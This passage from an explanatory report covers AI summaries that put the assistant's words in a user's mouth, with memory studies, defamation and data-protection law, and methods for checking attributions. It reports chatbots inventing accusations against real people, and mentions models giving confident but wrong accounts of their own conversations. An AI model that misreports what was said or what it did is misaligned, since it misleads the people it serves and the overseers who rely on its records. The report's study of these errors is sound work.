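| Reporter | The tool's output and, if they open it, the original speech or post | Whether the tool copied the words or composed them |
| Editor | A quotation in the reporter's draft | That a tool supplied it, unless the reporter mentions this |
| Reader | A quotation in a publication they may trust | How the publication obtained it |
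| Person quoted | That they never said it | The article, until it appears |

Only the reporters could easily have prevented these errors. In both cases the quote was attributed to a particular speech or blog post, so they could have looked for the words there. But quotation marks make it look as if someone has already copied the words from the source, so checking seems unnecessary.

The *Times* remark was a summary of Poilievre's views, so an editor might well have thought it sounded like him. The editor could discover that it wasn't a quotation only by comparing it with Poilievre's actual words.

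### How a summary can change a memory

A social worker or police officer checking an AI draft has an advantage over a newspaper editor, because they were present for what the draft describes. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how well witnessing an event protects people from mistakes in a summary of it. Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car approached a junction, turned and hit a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others saw a yield sign.

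Between 24 and 48 hours later, some participants read a summary that named the sign they had seen, while the others read one that the researchers had edited to name the other sign. All participants then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. In the main analysis of 328 people, 83.6% of those who read the consistent summary identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

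If the second group had forgotten the sign and guessed, about half would have been right, so a lower result suggests that the summary led some of them to the wrong answer. Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian-language article *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* that the participants answered the 11 other questions correctly 91.4% of the time on average, so they hadn't forgotten the video as a whole.

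The gap of nearly 39 percentage points probably overstates the harm. The consistent summary gave its readers the right answer, so their 83.6% doesn't measure unaided memory. The question also doesn't show whether the false detail replaced a memory or whether people who were unsure trusted the text. This distinction matters little for a reviewer, since the wrong sign would stay in the record either way.

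Knowing that an AI wrote the text didn't noticeably help. The researchers told some participants that the summary came from an AI and others that it came from a professional transcriber. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of the first group and 43.4% of the second answered correctly, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that people's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either.

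*First Impressions* (2026) similarly found that people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they trusted the reviews more, but the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it first. Warning reviewers that AI makes mistakes may therefore achieve little, because they can already believe this and still not notice a summary's influence on them.

The false sign was planted, so the 44.8% shows what happens after an error gets into a summary, not how often errors get in. In a separate test, Sim and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the animations. All 20 contained errors, and 19 left out the collision. Some attributed intentions to the people in the video that no viewer could have known. But two short animations are too few for a general error rate, and a witness would probably notice a missing collision more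 easily than a changed sign.

In the 1970s, psychologists began studying how misleading information in an experimenter's questions affects people's memory of an event. In experiments by Loftus, Miller and Burns in 1978, misleading information had more effect when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it immediately after the event. If that also holds for written records, a social worker who approves a week's notes on Friday will be easier to mislead about Monday's meeting than about one that has just ended.

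### Forgetting whose idea it was

A reviewer has to remember who came up with an idea to notice when a sentence wrongly credits it to the user. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller et al., 2025) tested this kind of memory with 184 participants.

Each participant listed five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When it helped, participants could paste its text and delete parts of it, but they could not type their own. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked whether they had come up with each idea alone or with AI. Few participants had expected a memory test.

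The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people identified the source of an idea correctly:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

People did worst when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words. They nearly always remembered working on these sentences, so most of the errors must have been claiming the idea as their own. Many participants said they had used writing style as a clue, which would mislead them here because the writing was theirs.

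When participants had written up the chatbot's ideas themselves, they were about as confident when they were wrong about the source as when they were right. So a reviewer who sincerely says "I'm sure that was my idea" may still be wrong.

The same could happen to Dana. Suppose the assistant suggests that her manager might be retaliating, and that evening she repeats the idea to a friend in her own words. If she later reads "Dana suspected that her manager was retaliating" in a summary of the chat, she may remember the idea as her own and approve the sentence.

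The researchers also mixed in 20 sentences that each participant had never seen. Participants said they remembered working on 27% of these sentences, and on 39% of the ones about problems they had worked on, even though each of those contained a distinctive name. One proposed using "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" to collect plastic. Of all these experiments, this is the closest to showing readers a summary that attributes an invented statement to them.

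### When the reader was the speaker

These experiments show that a written account can mislead people about something they watched, and that people confuse a chatbot's ideas with their own. None of them asked people to check a summary of their own conversation, so we can only infer how often users would overlook a false statement about what they said. There are reasons to expect users to do either better or worse than the participants did.

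Dana would have more reason to read carefully than a paid participant has to watch a cartoon accident closely. People also usually recognize material they produced better than material they only read or heard (the generation effect). Dana would surely be surprised to read in a summary that she had accused her manager of theft.

Zindulka and colleagues point out that producing material can make its source harder to remember when other people's contributions are similar. In one earlier experiment, people took turns solving word puzzles and copying an experimenter's sentences, and later misattributed much of the material. A long chat with an assistant could cause the same confusion, because both sides discuss the same problem and often use the same words.

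Users are probably also more likely to miss some kinds of error than others. In the car experiment, the planted detail was small and plausible, and viewers had no reason to memorize it. A lost "might" or "could it be" is much the same. Dana would probably object to "Dana accuses her manager of retaliation" but might well accept "Dana asked whether her manager was retaliating", although that also attributes the assistant's idea to her. If so, users would correct the most obvious errors and leave the subtler ones, and the corrected record would look more trustworthy than it was. Researchers could test this prediction by giving people altered summaries of their own chats.

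A reviewer's task is also harder than the participants' in one respect. The researchers asked participants directly about the sign or the source of an idea, but a reviewer reading a summary has to decide which sentences to question.

### Comparing the draft with the original

Giving reviewers the original, or specifically asking them to look for errors, seems to help. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false information impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it.

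The researchers tested two safeguards: having people actively look for errors in the report, and having them watch the body-camera footage. They call the safeguards "largely effective" in the paper's abstract, but describe only "partial protection" in the abstract of their conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Neither abstract gives the size of the effect, so either safeguard may still miss many errors.

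The false information had more influence on people who strongly identified with the police. This is worrying for this use of AI, because the people who review police reports are usually police officers. However, the participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there might resist a false detail better.

Footage also has an advantage over memory for finding errors, because reading the report can't change what the camera recorded. An officer who plays back the driver's words will hear "my brother's been drinking", even if the officer now remembers something else. A social worker can likewise check the recording, an asylum decision-maker the transcript, and a journalist the original post.

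Playing back a long recording takes time, and people often adopt these tools because they are short of time. Reviewers also need the recording to still exist when a dispute arises. If a council deleted the audio after the social worker approved the note, and the client later denied having mentioned suicide, the social worker would have to rely on their memory of the conversation, which the note may already have changed.

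## What the law offers a person who is misquoted by an AI system

A false summary can harm the person it misquotes and other people it mentions. Suppose an AI assistant provided by Dana's employer writes the summary "Dana accuses her manager of retaliation", and it reaches HR. The summary makes it look as if Dana made an accusation she never made, and as if her manager punished her for complaining. Either of them might sue for defamation, ask for a correction under data protection law, or find the summary used as evidence in a dispute. The law differs between the US, the EU and the UK. Most AI cases so far concern chatbots that invented facts about people who weren't in the conversation, so much of what follows is untested for someone in Dana's position.

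### Two claims from one sentence

Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation. In the US, a claimant must show a false statement of fact about them, publication to someone else, fault and harm, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Dana and her manager would have to prove different things:

| | Dana | Her manager |
|---|---|---|
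| What is false | That she made an accusation | That the manager retaliated |
| Best evidence | The transcript of her chat | Records showing why the deadline moved |
| Possible harm | She looks disloyal or unfair | The manager looks vindictive |
| If only Dana reads it | No publication | Possibly publication to one person |

The words "Dana accuses" wouldn't necessarily protect whoever circulated the summary, because American and English courts generally treat repeating an accusation as making it. The manager's claim would therefore depend on the real reason for the deadline changes. If the manager did retaliate, the claim would fail even though Dana never alleged retaliation. An English defendant must prove the statement true, whereas an American claimant often has to prove it false.

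Dana's claim doesn't depend on what the manager did, but she would have to show that the false report lowers her reputation. That may be hard, because many people would think no worse of an employee for complaining. Her case would be stronger if colleagues knew the complaint was baseless and thought she was a liar.

### When an altered quotation becomes defamatory

The leading American case on misquotation is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives, and quoted him at length. More than 40 hours of tape did not contain the six disputed passages as printed. Malcolm said that some of their conversations had not been recorded, but Masson disputed this.

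One passage quoted Masson as saying he was "like an intellectual gigolo" whom senior analysts enjoyed in private but wouldn't take out in public. On tape, he had said that they considered him "a private asset but a public liability" and that he was too junior for them to be seen with. Another passage quoted him as saying he changed his middle name because "it sounded better", but on tape he had said he "just liked" it.

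The Court held that a deliberate alteration of a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Masson had argued that any knowing change beyond grammar or syntax made a quotation false. The Court rejected this rule because reporters routinely tidy up speech and reconstruct it from notes. It also rejected the appeals court's rule, which protected an altered quotation if it was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. Quotation marks indicate that the writer is reproducing the speaker's words, not interpreting them.

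By that standard, five of the six passages could go to a jury. The exception was "it sounded better", which meant much the same as what Masson had said. Masson still lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but decided they weren't written with the recklessness that libel required.

The Court described two ways an invented quotation can injure someone. It can include a false factual claim about the speaker, such as that they were convicted of a crime. It can also make the speaker look bad for having said it, whether or not the content is true. Dana's complaint is of the second kind. The Court added that people readily believe statements that damage the person making them, so a summary in which Dana admitted to missing deadlines on purpose could harm her more than the same claim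 from a colleague.

This legal test is more lenient than the word-for-word test for quotations. A record that quoted Dana as writing "I'm uncertain" instead of "I'm not sure" would misquote her without defaming her, but turning her question into an accusation changes the meaning. The Court noted that even an exact quotation may distort what the speaker meant if it is taken out of context.

AI summaries usually paraphrase without quotation marks, which makes it easier for a defendant to argue that "accuses" was a fair reading of an ambiguous question. That argument is weak here because Dana's next message was "I'm not sure". *Masson* also concerned a public figure, who had to prove that the writer knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. As a private person, Dana would usually have to prove only negligence.

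### A memory entry that only the user sees

One reader can be enough for publication, so an HR officer who opens the summary would satisfy this requirement for both Dana and her manager.

If an AI system's memory contains the false entry "Dana believes her manager is retaliating" and only Dana reads it, nobody else has learned anything false about her. Whether anyone else saw the false statement mattered in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware case. The judge had to consider whether the claimant, Robby Starbuck, might have been the only person to receive the chatbot answers he was suing over. She let the case continue partly because she could infer that other users had received them.

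When the claim is about Dana's manager, though, Dana is a third party. If she opens her memory settings and reads "Dana's manager is retaliating against her", the claim has reached one person other than the manager, which might technically be publication. But the entry is unlikely to change her opinion of the manager, because she already knows as much as anyone about what she said and how the manager treats her.

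Often no person reads the entry. A model retrieves it and writes a slightly colder email, as in the earlier examples. Defamation law developed around human readers, and it is untested whether giving a false statement to a model could count as publication. If the model repeats the claim in an email that Dana sends, a person receives it, but Dana has published it herself.

It is also unclear who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, calls this one of the most difficult questions an English court will face. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. Quinn Emanuel considers it unsettled whether this protection covers AI output, while Volokh and Bambauer think it does not. A company might argue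 that a summary only repackages what the user typed, but that argument fits Dana's case badly because she didn't type the accusation.

An employer that circulates the summary would have a more familiar defence, because American and English law both protect many honest communications between people with a legitimate shared interest, such as a manager's report to HR. Bad faith can defeat this protection, so the employer's position would weaken if HR kept circulating the summary after seeing the chat.

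### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first major American ruling on AI defamation also arose from a false summary. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT warned that it couldn't open the link to the complaint. After further requests, it produced a summary containing an invented allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled from the foundation. Riehl had the complaint and established within about 90 minutes that the summary was wrong.

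A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, describes its reasons:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and his experience of ChatGPT's inventions.
- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He was also a public figure, and nothing showed that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was reckless about it.
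- **Damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he hadn't asked for a retraction.

The ruling on meaning would help an AI company much less in Dana's case. An HR officer may have seen a general warning that AI makes mistakes, but wouldn't have been told that the model couldn't read the chat. The officer also may not have the original to compare with the summary, since people often read a summary because they weren't present.

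The ruling on fault is a greater obstacle. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. The court replied that this reasoning would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. High error rates like those in the summarization studies would therefore not be enough to prove negligence. Dana would do better to show that the company skipped a specific check that other companies used. Even that may be difficult because, as Goldman points out, a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard that courts judge it by.

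Fault may be easier to prove against a person who passed the statement on. Quinn Emanuel notes that saved prompts and outputs can show what that person knew. If an HR officer had Dana's chat open and still wrote to colleagues that she had accused her manager, the record would show it. The UK social workers discussed earlier could also face legal consequences for errors in AI-drafted notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

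English law doesn't generally require a claimant to prove negligence, but under the Defamation Act 2013 the statement must have caused, or be likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Tedone thinks a claimant would struggle to meet this test if the only person who read the statement didn't believe it. Dana might meet it if HR believed the summary and her employer then passed her over for promotion.

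### Later defamation suits

Starbuck's suit against Google is the most important American case since *Walters*. Starbuck, a conservative activist, objects to 22 statements Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a false criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. She decided only that Starbuck might be able to prove his case, which is all Delaware law requires at this stage.

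Part of Starbuck's evidence is an answer in which the chatbot allegedly reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he couldn't call the chatbot unreliable and then rely on its answer. Adams accepted the figure for now because it was possible that the system kept such a count and had reported it correctly. The figure may be rejected on closer examination, because the coding-agent cases showed that a model can give a confident but wrong account of its own conversation, and this figure concerns conversations with millions of other people.

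Adams distinguished *Walters* in two ways that matter for Dana. The Georgia court had evidence about which warnings the reader saw, but Adams had none, so she postponed deciding the effect of Google's disclaimers. Starbuck also says he sent Google's legal department two written notices before the statements in question appeared, whereas Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was likely to be false. If Dana reports a false summary in writing and the system repeats the claim, she will have better evidence of fault than she had the first time.

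Several other cases show how varied the claims and outcomes are:

| Case | Alleged output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* (US) | Bing merged an aerospace educator with a convicted terrorist | Sent to arbitration in October 2024 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* (US) | Starbuck took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| *LTL LED v. Google* (US) | Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
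| *ANI v. OpenAI* (India) | A news agency had carried an interview that never took place | Undecided in early 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google (Germany) | False claims about the companies in search summaries | Preliminary injunction in May 2026 |

The Indian case comes closest to misquotation, because the news agency ANI complains that ChatGPT credited it with content it never published. The solar company, which trades as Wolf River Electric, has the clearest evidence of harm. It says customers cancelled contracts after reading Google's summary. In a letter quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), it put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Its total claim exceeds $100 million.

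*Battle* suggests that Dana and her manager may not have the same access to the courts. Users of AI products often accept terms that send disputes to private arbitration, so Dana may be unable to sue the provider over her personal account. Her manager may never have agreed to those terms.

A Munich court held Google directly responsible for false statements in AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with search results. It prohibited Google from repeating specific claims about two publishers, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court treated the Overviews as Google's own words. The court also found that they had no free speech protection because an algorithm had produced them, according to Security Management. Google said it would appeal.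 The decision applies German law, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere in the EU. For someone like Dana, an order to stop repeating a false statement may be more useful than damages.

### Correcting the record under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) avoids some of these difficulties. It applies to information about an identifiable person, so a false memory entry can breach it even if only Dana has seen the entry. She also doesn't have to show damage to her reputation to get the entry corrected. The UK has kept very similar rules since leaving the EU.

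Article 5 requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Dana could use several rights together:

1. Under Article 15, she asks for a copy of the data about her, which should include the summary and any memory entries.
2. Under Article 16, she asks the organization to correct false statements and complete misleading ones. "Dana asked about the reason for the changes" might need the addition that she said she wasn't sure.
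3. Under Article 18, she asks it to restrict use of the disputed data while it checks the facts.
4. Under Article 19, the organization tells recipients such as HR about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Dana would write to the AI provider if she used a personal account, or probably to her employer if it supplied the assistant and decided how to use the summaries. The organization normally has one month to respond.

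Dana's manager has rights too, because the entry "Dana's manager is retaliating against her" is also information about the manager. But the manager is unlikely to know the entry exists, and the provider would have to protect Dana's privacy when answering a request about her account.

Opinions also count as personal data, as the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Nowak* (2017) under the GDPR's predecessor. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The comments were also information about the examiner, because they recorded the examiner's opinion.

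The right to correct data didn't allow Nowak to improve his answers afterwards, because a wrong answer accurately recorded what he knew at the time. But the court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, a mix-up ascribed another candidate's answers to him, or the comments failed to record what the examiner actually thought.

That reasoning fits AI records well. Dana could object to a record that attributes the assistant's words to her, but she couldn't use Article 16 to remove a question she now regrets asking. No court appears to have tested this use of *Nowak* in a case about AI memory, although the mixed-up exam scripts are a close parallel.

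Under guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, an opinion isn't inaccurate merely because the person it concerns disagrees, but the record must make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. The office also advises organizations to record AI inferences as statistically informed guesses instead of facts. Under this approach, if Dana didn't suspect her manager, "Dana suspects her manager" would be inaccurate, but "The assistant infers that Dana suspects her manager" could still be an accurate record of a mistaken inference.

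UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The word "misleading" could help a person whose "I'm not sure" is left out of a summary that states nothing false.

The privacy organization noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under the accuracy rules. In April 2024 it told the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the answer. In March 2025 it complained to the Norwegian regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed this with correct details about his family and home town.

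Both complaints concern answers that a model generated from its training, and such answers are hard to correct individually. A memory entry or meeting summary is ordinary stored text that the company can edit or delete, so "we can't correct it" would be a much weaker excuse in Dana's case. Deleting the text may still leave copies in emails or other people's notes.

The US has no general equivalent of these rights. Californians can ask many businesses to correct inaccurate personal information, and federal health privacy rules let patients request changes to their medical records. Where no such law applies, an American misquoted by an AI system may have to rely on the company's own correction tools.

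### AI notes and chat summaries as evidence

AI records can also matter in lawsuits unrelated to defamation. Lawyers for employees in the US now routinely request meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). Lawyers may be able to obtain chatbot conversations too. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) reports that in February 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Claude. Courts differ on how far such requests can go, according to the ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*.

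Lindsay Waninger's pending sex discrimination lawsuit under New Jersey law depends heavily on an AI transcript. She says that Marathon Engineering fired her on a video call and that its notetaker, Fireflies, kept recording after she left. She then received a link to the transcript, in which a supervisor allegedly hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man", according to FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI*. No court had ruled on the allegations when The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call Into a* described the case in August 2026.

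Obtaining a document doesn't mean that a court will accept it as evidence. Recall the meeting in which Dana said "Not okay with me" and the transcript lost the "Not". Suppose her employer later blames her for dropping the second review and offers the AI notes, which state that she agreed. The US Federal Rules of Evidence would treat the notes differently from the recording:

| Rule | The recording | The AI notes |
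|---|---|---|
| A party's own statement (801) | The employer can use Dana's words against her | The employer must first show that she said this or accepted the notes as correct |
| Business records (803) | May qualify if the company routinely records meetings | Nobody with knowledge of the meeting wrote them, and Dana can argue that the method was unreliable |
| Original required (1002) | It is the original | They generally can't replace the recording as proof of what it contains |
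| Summaries of large volumes of material (1006) | The employer must make it available for checking | A single meeting may be too short to need a summary |

The employer could reply that the participants knew what happened in the meeting and that their words passed directly into the notes. That argument is reasonable for a transcript but weaker for a summary, in which a model chose the verb "agreed". The rule on originals doesn't stop someone from testifying about what they heard Dana say, and it allows other evidence if the recording was lost without bad faith.

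Under Rule 801, a party can adopt someone else's statement, and courts sometimes infer adoption from silence if a reasonable person would have objected. If HR sent Dana the notes and asked for corrections, her failure to reply might count against her. The argument would be much weaker for a memory entry she had never opened. A short email saying "I objected to dropping the review" would protect her in either case.

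The hearsay rules restrict the use of statements that people make outside court, partly because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. American courts generally don't treat a machine's own output as hearsay, since no person made the statement. The rules may therefore not cover an AI summary, even though nobody can cross-examine the model about why it wrote "agreed". The side offering the summary still has to show that the process produces accurate results, but the judge may have little information about the error rate.

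In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. It covers output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. The rule might not cover AI meeting notes, because a person who only reported what was said at a meeting would normally be an ordinary witness.

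In England and Wales, civil courts usually admit hearsay and decide how much weight to give it. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they consider whether a statement was made at the time of the events, whether it involves several layers of hearsay and whether it is an edited account. The first factor would add to the weight of AI notes, and the other two would reduce it. Criminal courts are stricter. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 requires proof that the information was accurate.

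The EU has no single code of evidence for ordinary civil trials, so national law determines how courts treat an AI summary. In Britain, a dispute like Dana's would probably go to an employment tribunal, which isn't bound by the courts' rules on admissibility. The tribunal could therefore read the AI notes even if the recording no longer existed, and Dana would have to persuade it that the notes were wrong.

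## How to check whether an attributed statement was made

Dana has to show what she did and didn't say, whether she asks for a correction or disputes AI notes at a tribunal. If the transcript survives, a person or a program can check each attribution in the summary against it.

### A five-step check

1. **Split the summary into single attributions.** Each has one source, one content and one attitude.
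2. **Find candidate turns.** Search for the same words and for related ideas. Include the turn before each candidate, since "Yes" means little without the question, and any later turn that might correct it.
3. **Confirm the speaker.** Use the role label, or the recording if software assigned the names. As in the test for memory notes, a claim belongs to whoever established all of it.
4. **Test the content.** Ask whether it follows from what that speaker said or clearly accepted.
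5. **Compare the attitude.** Check whether the speaker asked, suspected, asserted or promised it.

For the summary of Dana's chat, the steps give these results:

| Step | "Dana accuses her manager of retaliation" |
|---|---|
| Split | One attribution: Dana (source), that her manager retaliated (content), accusing (attitude) |
| Find turns | The assistant's "It might be retaliation", Dana's question before it and her "I'm not sure" after it |
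| Confirm speaker | Only the assistant mentioned retaliation |
| Test content | Dana asked whether her complaint was the reason for the changes, which is a different claim |
| Compare attitude | Dana asked a question and then said she wasn't sure, so she accused nobody |

The attribution fails at the third step, but the last two steps help correct it. Changing only the name would give "The assistant accuses Dana's manager of retaliation", which is also wrong because the assistant said "might".

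A program that compares the summary with the whole transcript at once can miss speaker errors such as "Dana said it might be retaliation".

Splitting a statement into separate claims can also drop a condition. For example, Dana might say she will go to HR if the deadline moves again, and a program might extract only "Dana said she will go to HR". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if including it would change the verdict. Including Dana's condition would change the verdict, so the extracted claim has to keep it.

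If no turn supports an attribution, "not found" is a safer verdict than "never said" unless the record is complete. Dana might have made the statement in another chat or in a file she uploaded. Legal citation checkers have the same problem when a real case is missing from their database. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI systems on excerpts from US legal briefs. Of the correct citations that a free case database didn't contain, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

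### Exact matching for quotations

A program can check a quotation by searching for it in the named speaker's turns. It should search each turn separately, because joining the turns could create a sentence that begins in one and ends in another.

Trivial differences can make a strict search fail, so programs often convert both texts to a standard form first, a step known as normalization. Some differences are safer to ignore than others:

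| Difference | Safe to ignore? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Curly or straight quotation marks, extra spaces, line breaks | Yes | They affect only appearance |
| British or American spelling | Usually | "Favour" and "favor" are the same word |
| Capital letters | Usually | "US" and "us" are an exception |
| Question marks | No | "Retaliation?" would match "Retaliation." |
| Commas and hyphens | No | "I want to re-sign" would match "I want to resign" |
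| Single letters | No | "I can now work Fridays" would match "I can not work Fridays" |
| Short common words | No | Some search tools drop "not" and "if" |

A looser search is still useful for finding the passage, as long as a strict comparison follows.

Language models are a poor substitute for this comparison. Liu and colleagues created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, and an agent built on GPT-5 found 95.2% of them. Ordinary software could have found them all by comparing each quotation with the text of the cited case.

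### Accurate quotations that mislead

A quotation can match its source exactly and still misrepresent the speaker. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes a system that answered a question about Indian law with the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The words were in the source, but as one option in a multiple-choice question. In answers made up of quotations, the system's citations failed to support its claims only when the quotations were taken out of context.

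Suppose Dana pastes in an HR form and asks which box to tick, and one option reads, "My manager retaliated against me." That sentence appears word for word in her turn, so it passes both the speaker check and the exact match. Only the rest of her message shows that she was asking about the option rather than claiming her manager had retaliated.

Journalists also take quotations out of context. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for headline quotations that change the speaker's intention. It looks for headline quotations that have no match in meaning among the quotations in the article's body. This works only if the body is accurate, so someone checking a statement attributed to a user should read the original turn in full, along with the turns around it.

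### Entailment, questions and judges

A paraphrase uses different words, so checking it requires a comparison of meaning. There are three common methods.

**Entailment models** take a premise and a hypothesis and classify the hypothesis as definitely correct given the premise (entailed), definitely incorrect (contradicted) or neither (neutral). When they are used to check an attribution, the premise should include the speaker's name, as in *Dana asked, "Could it be because I complained about overtime?"* Otherwise the input doesn't show who said it.

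A hypothesis can be entailed by what a speaker said even if the speaker only implied it. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." Sophie explicitly claims to be tired but only implies that she would prefer not to go, so a record should label that preference as an inference.

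Havaldar and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four standard datasets. With three of them, the model recognized over 90% of explicit entailments but only 50–53% of implied ones. When checking attributions, it can be right to reject an implied statement, but a model that accepts about half of them is unpredictable. Training on examples of both kinds worked much better, and a model trained to distinguish explicit from implied entailments was 97.3% accurate on test data of the same type.

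**Question-answering metrics** generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and compare the answers with the summary. They can miss an error that is built into a question. "What does Dana accuse her manager of?" presupposes that she made an accusation, and a model reading the chat might answer "retaliation", which matches the summary. Asking "Who mentioned retaliation?" would expose the mistake.

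**Language-model judges** receive the conversation, the summary and instructions for finding errors. They can check the speaker, content and attitude together, and developers can rewrite the instructions to change what the judges check.

Ferracane and colleagues compared these methods in 2024. In their own method, they asked ChatGPT to list unsupported wording in a summary, then rate from 1 to 5 how well the conversation supported each item. They counted any rating below 5 as an error. Another version used a separate prompt for each type of error.

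The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries a method catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores about 50%.

| Method | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering (QAFactEval) | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| Question answering (QuestEval) | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Entailment (SummaC-ZS) | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Entailment (SummaC-Conv) | 51.2% | 46.9% |
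| ChatGPT, one prompt | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, list then rate | 72.2% | 64.8% |
| ChatGPT, separate prompt for each error type | 75.6% | 70.3% |

The question-answering and entailment metrics did no better than guessing. The ChatGPT methods did better, but all of them had more trouble with summaries by the newer models. Separate prompts helped particularly with circumstantial inferences. The best method found only 31% of the wording annotators marked in the newer models' summaries, so it was much better at recognizing a faulty summary than at locating the fault.

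### Which errors judges miss

Ramnath and colleagues tested four more recent judges on the chat summaries they had annotated. They gave each judge a definition and examples of one type of error at a time, and asked whether each sentence contained it. These are the balanced accuracies for whole summaries:

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
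| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Extrinsic conversation (invented statements) | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Extrinsic context (added explanations) | 72.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| Wrong order of turns | 78.4% | 73.4% | 72.7% | 54.4% |
| Wrong linking of details | 68.8% | 54.1% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Missed turn | 82.9% | 60.3% | 64.3% | 54.8% |

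The model judges did worst on changes in meaning, so they would be least reliable on the change from "could it be" to "accuses". Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models accept such changes more than the annotators did.

Models also have trouble working out who believes what in news text. Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, got their best results by using a separate program to find the events in a sentence. Models then identified the quoted sources and judged how far the writer and each source presented each event as true. For example, if a company says it is phasing out a product, it presents this as true, while the writer only reports it. DeepSeek R1, the best model for quoted sources, scored 77.6% for the writer's beliefs but only 25.3% for the sources' beliefs, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

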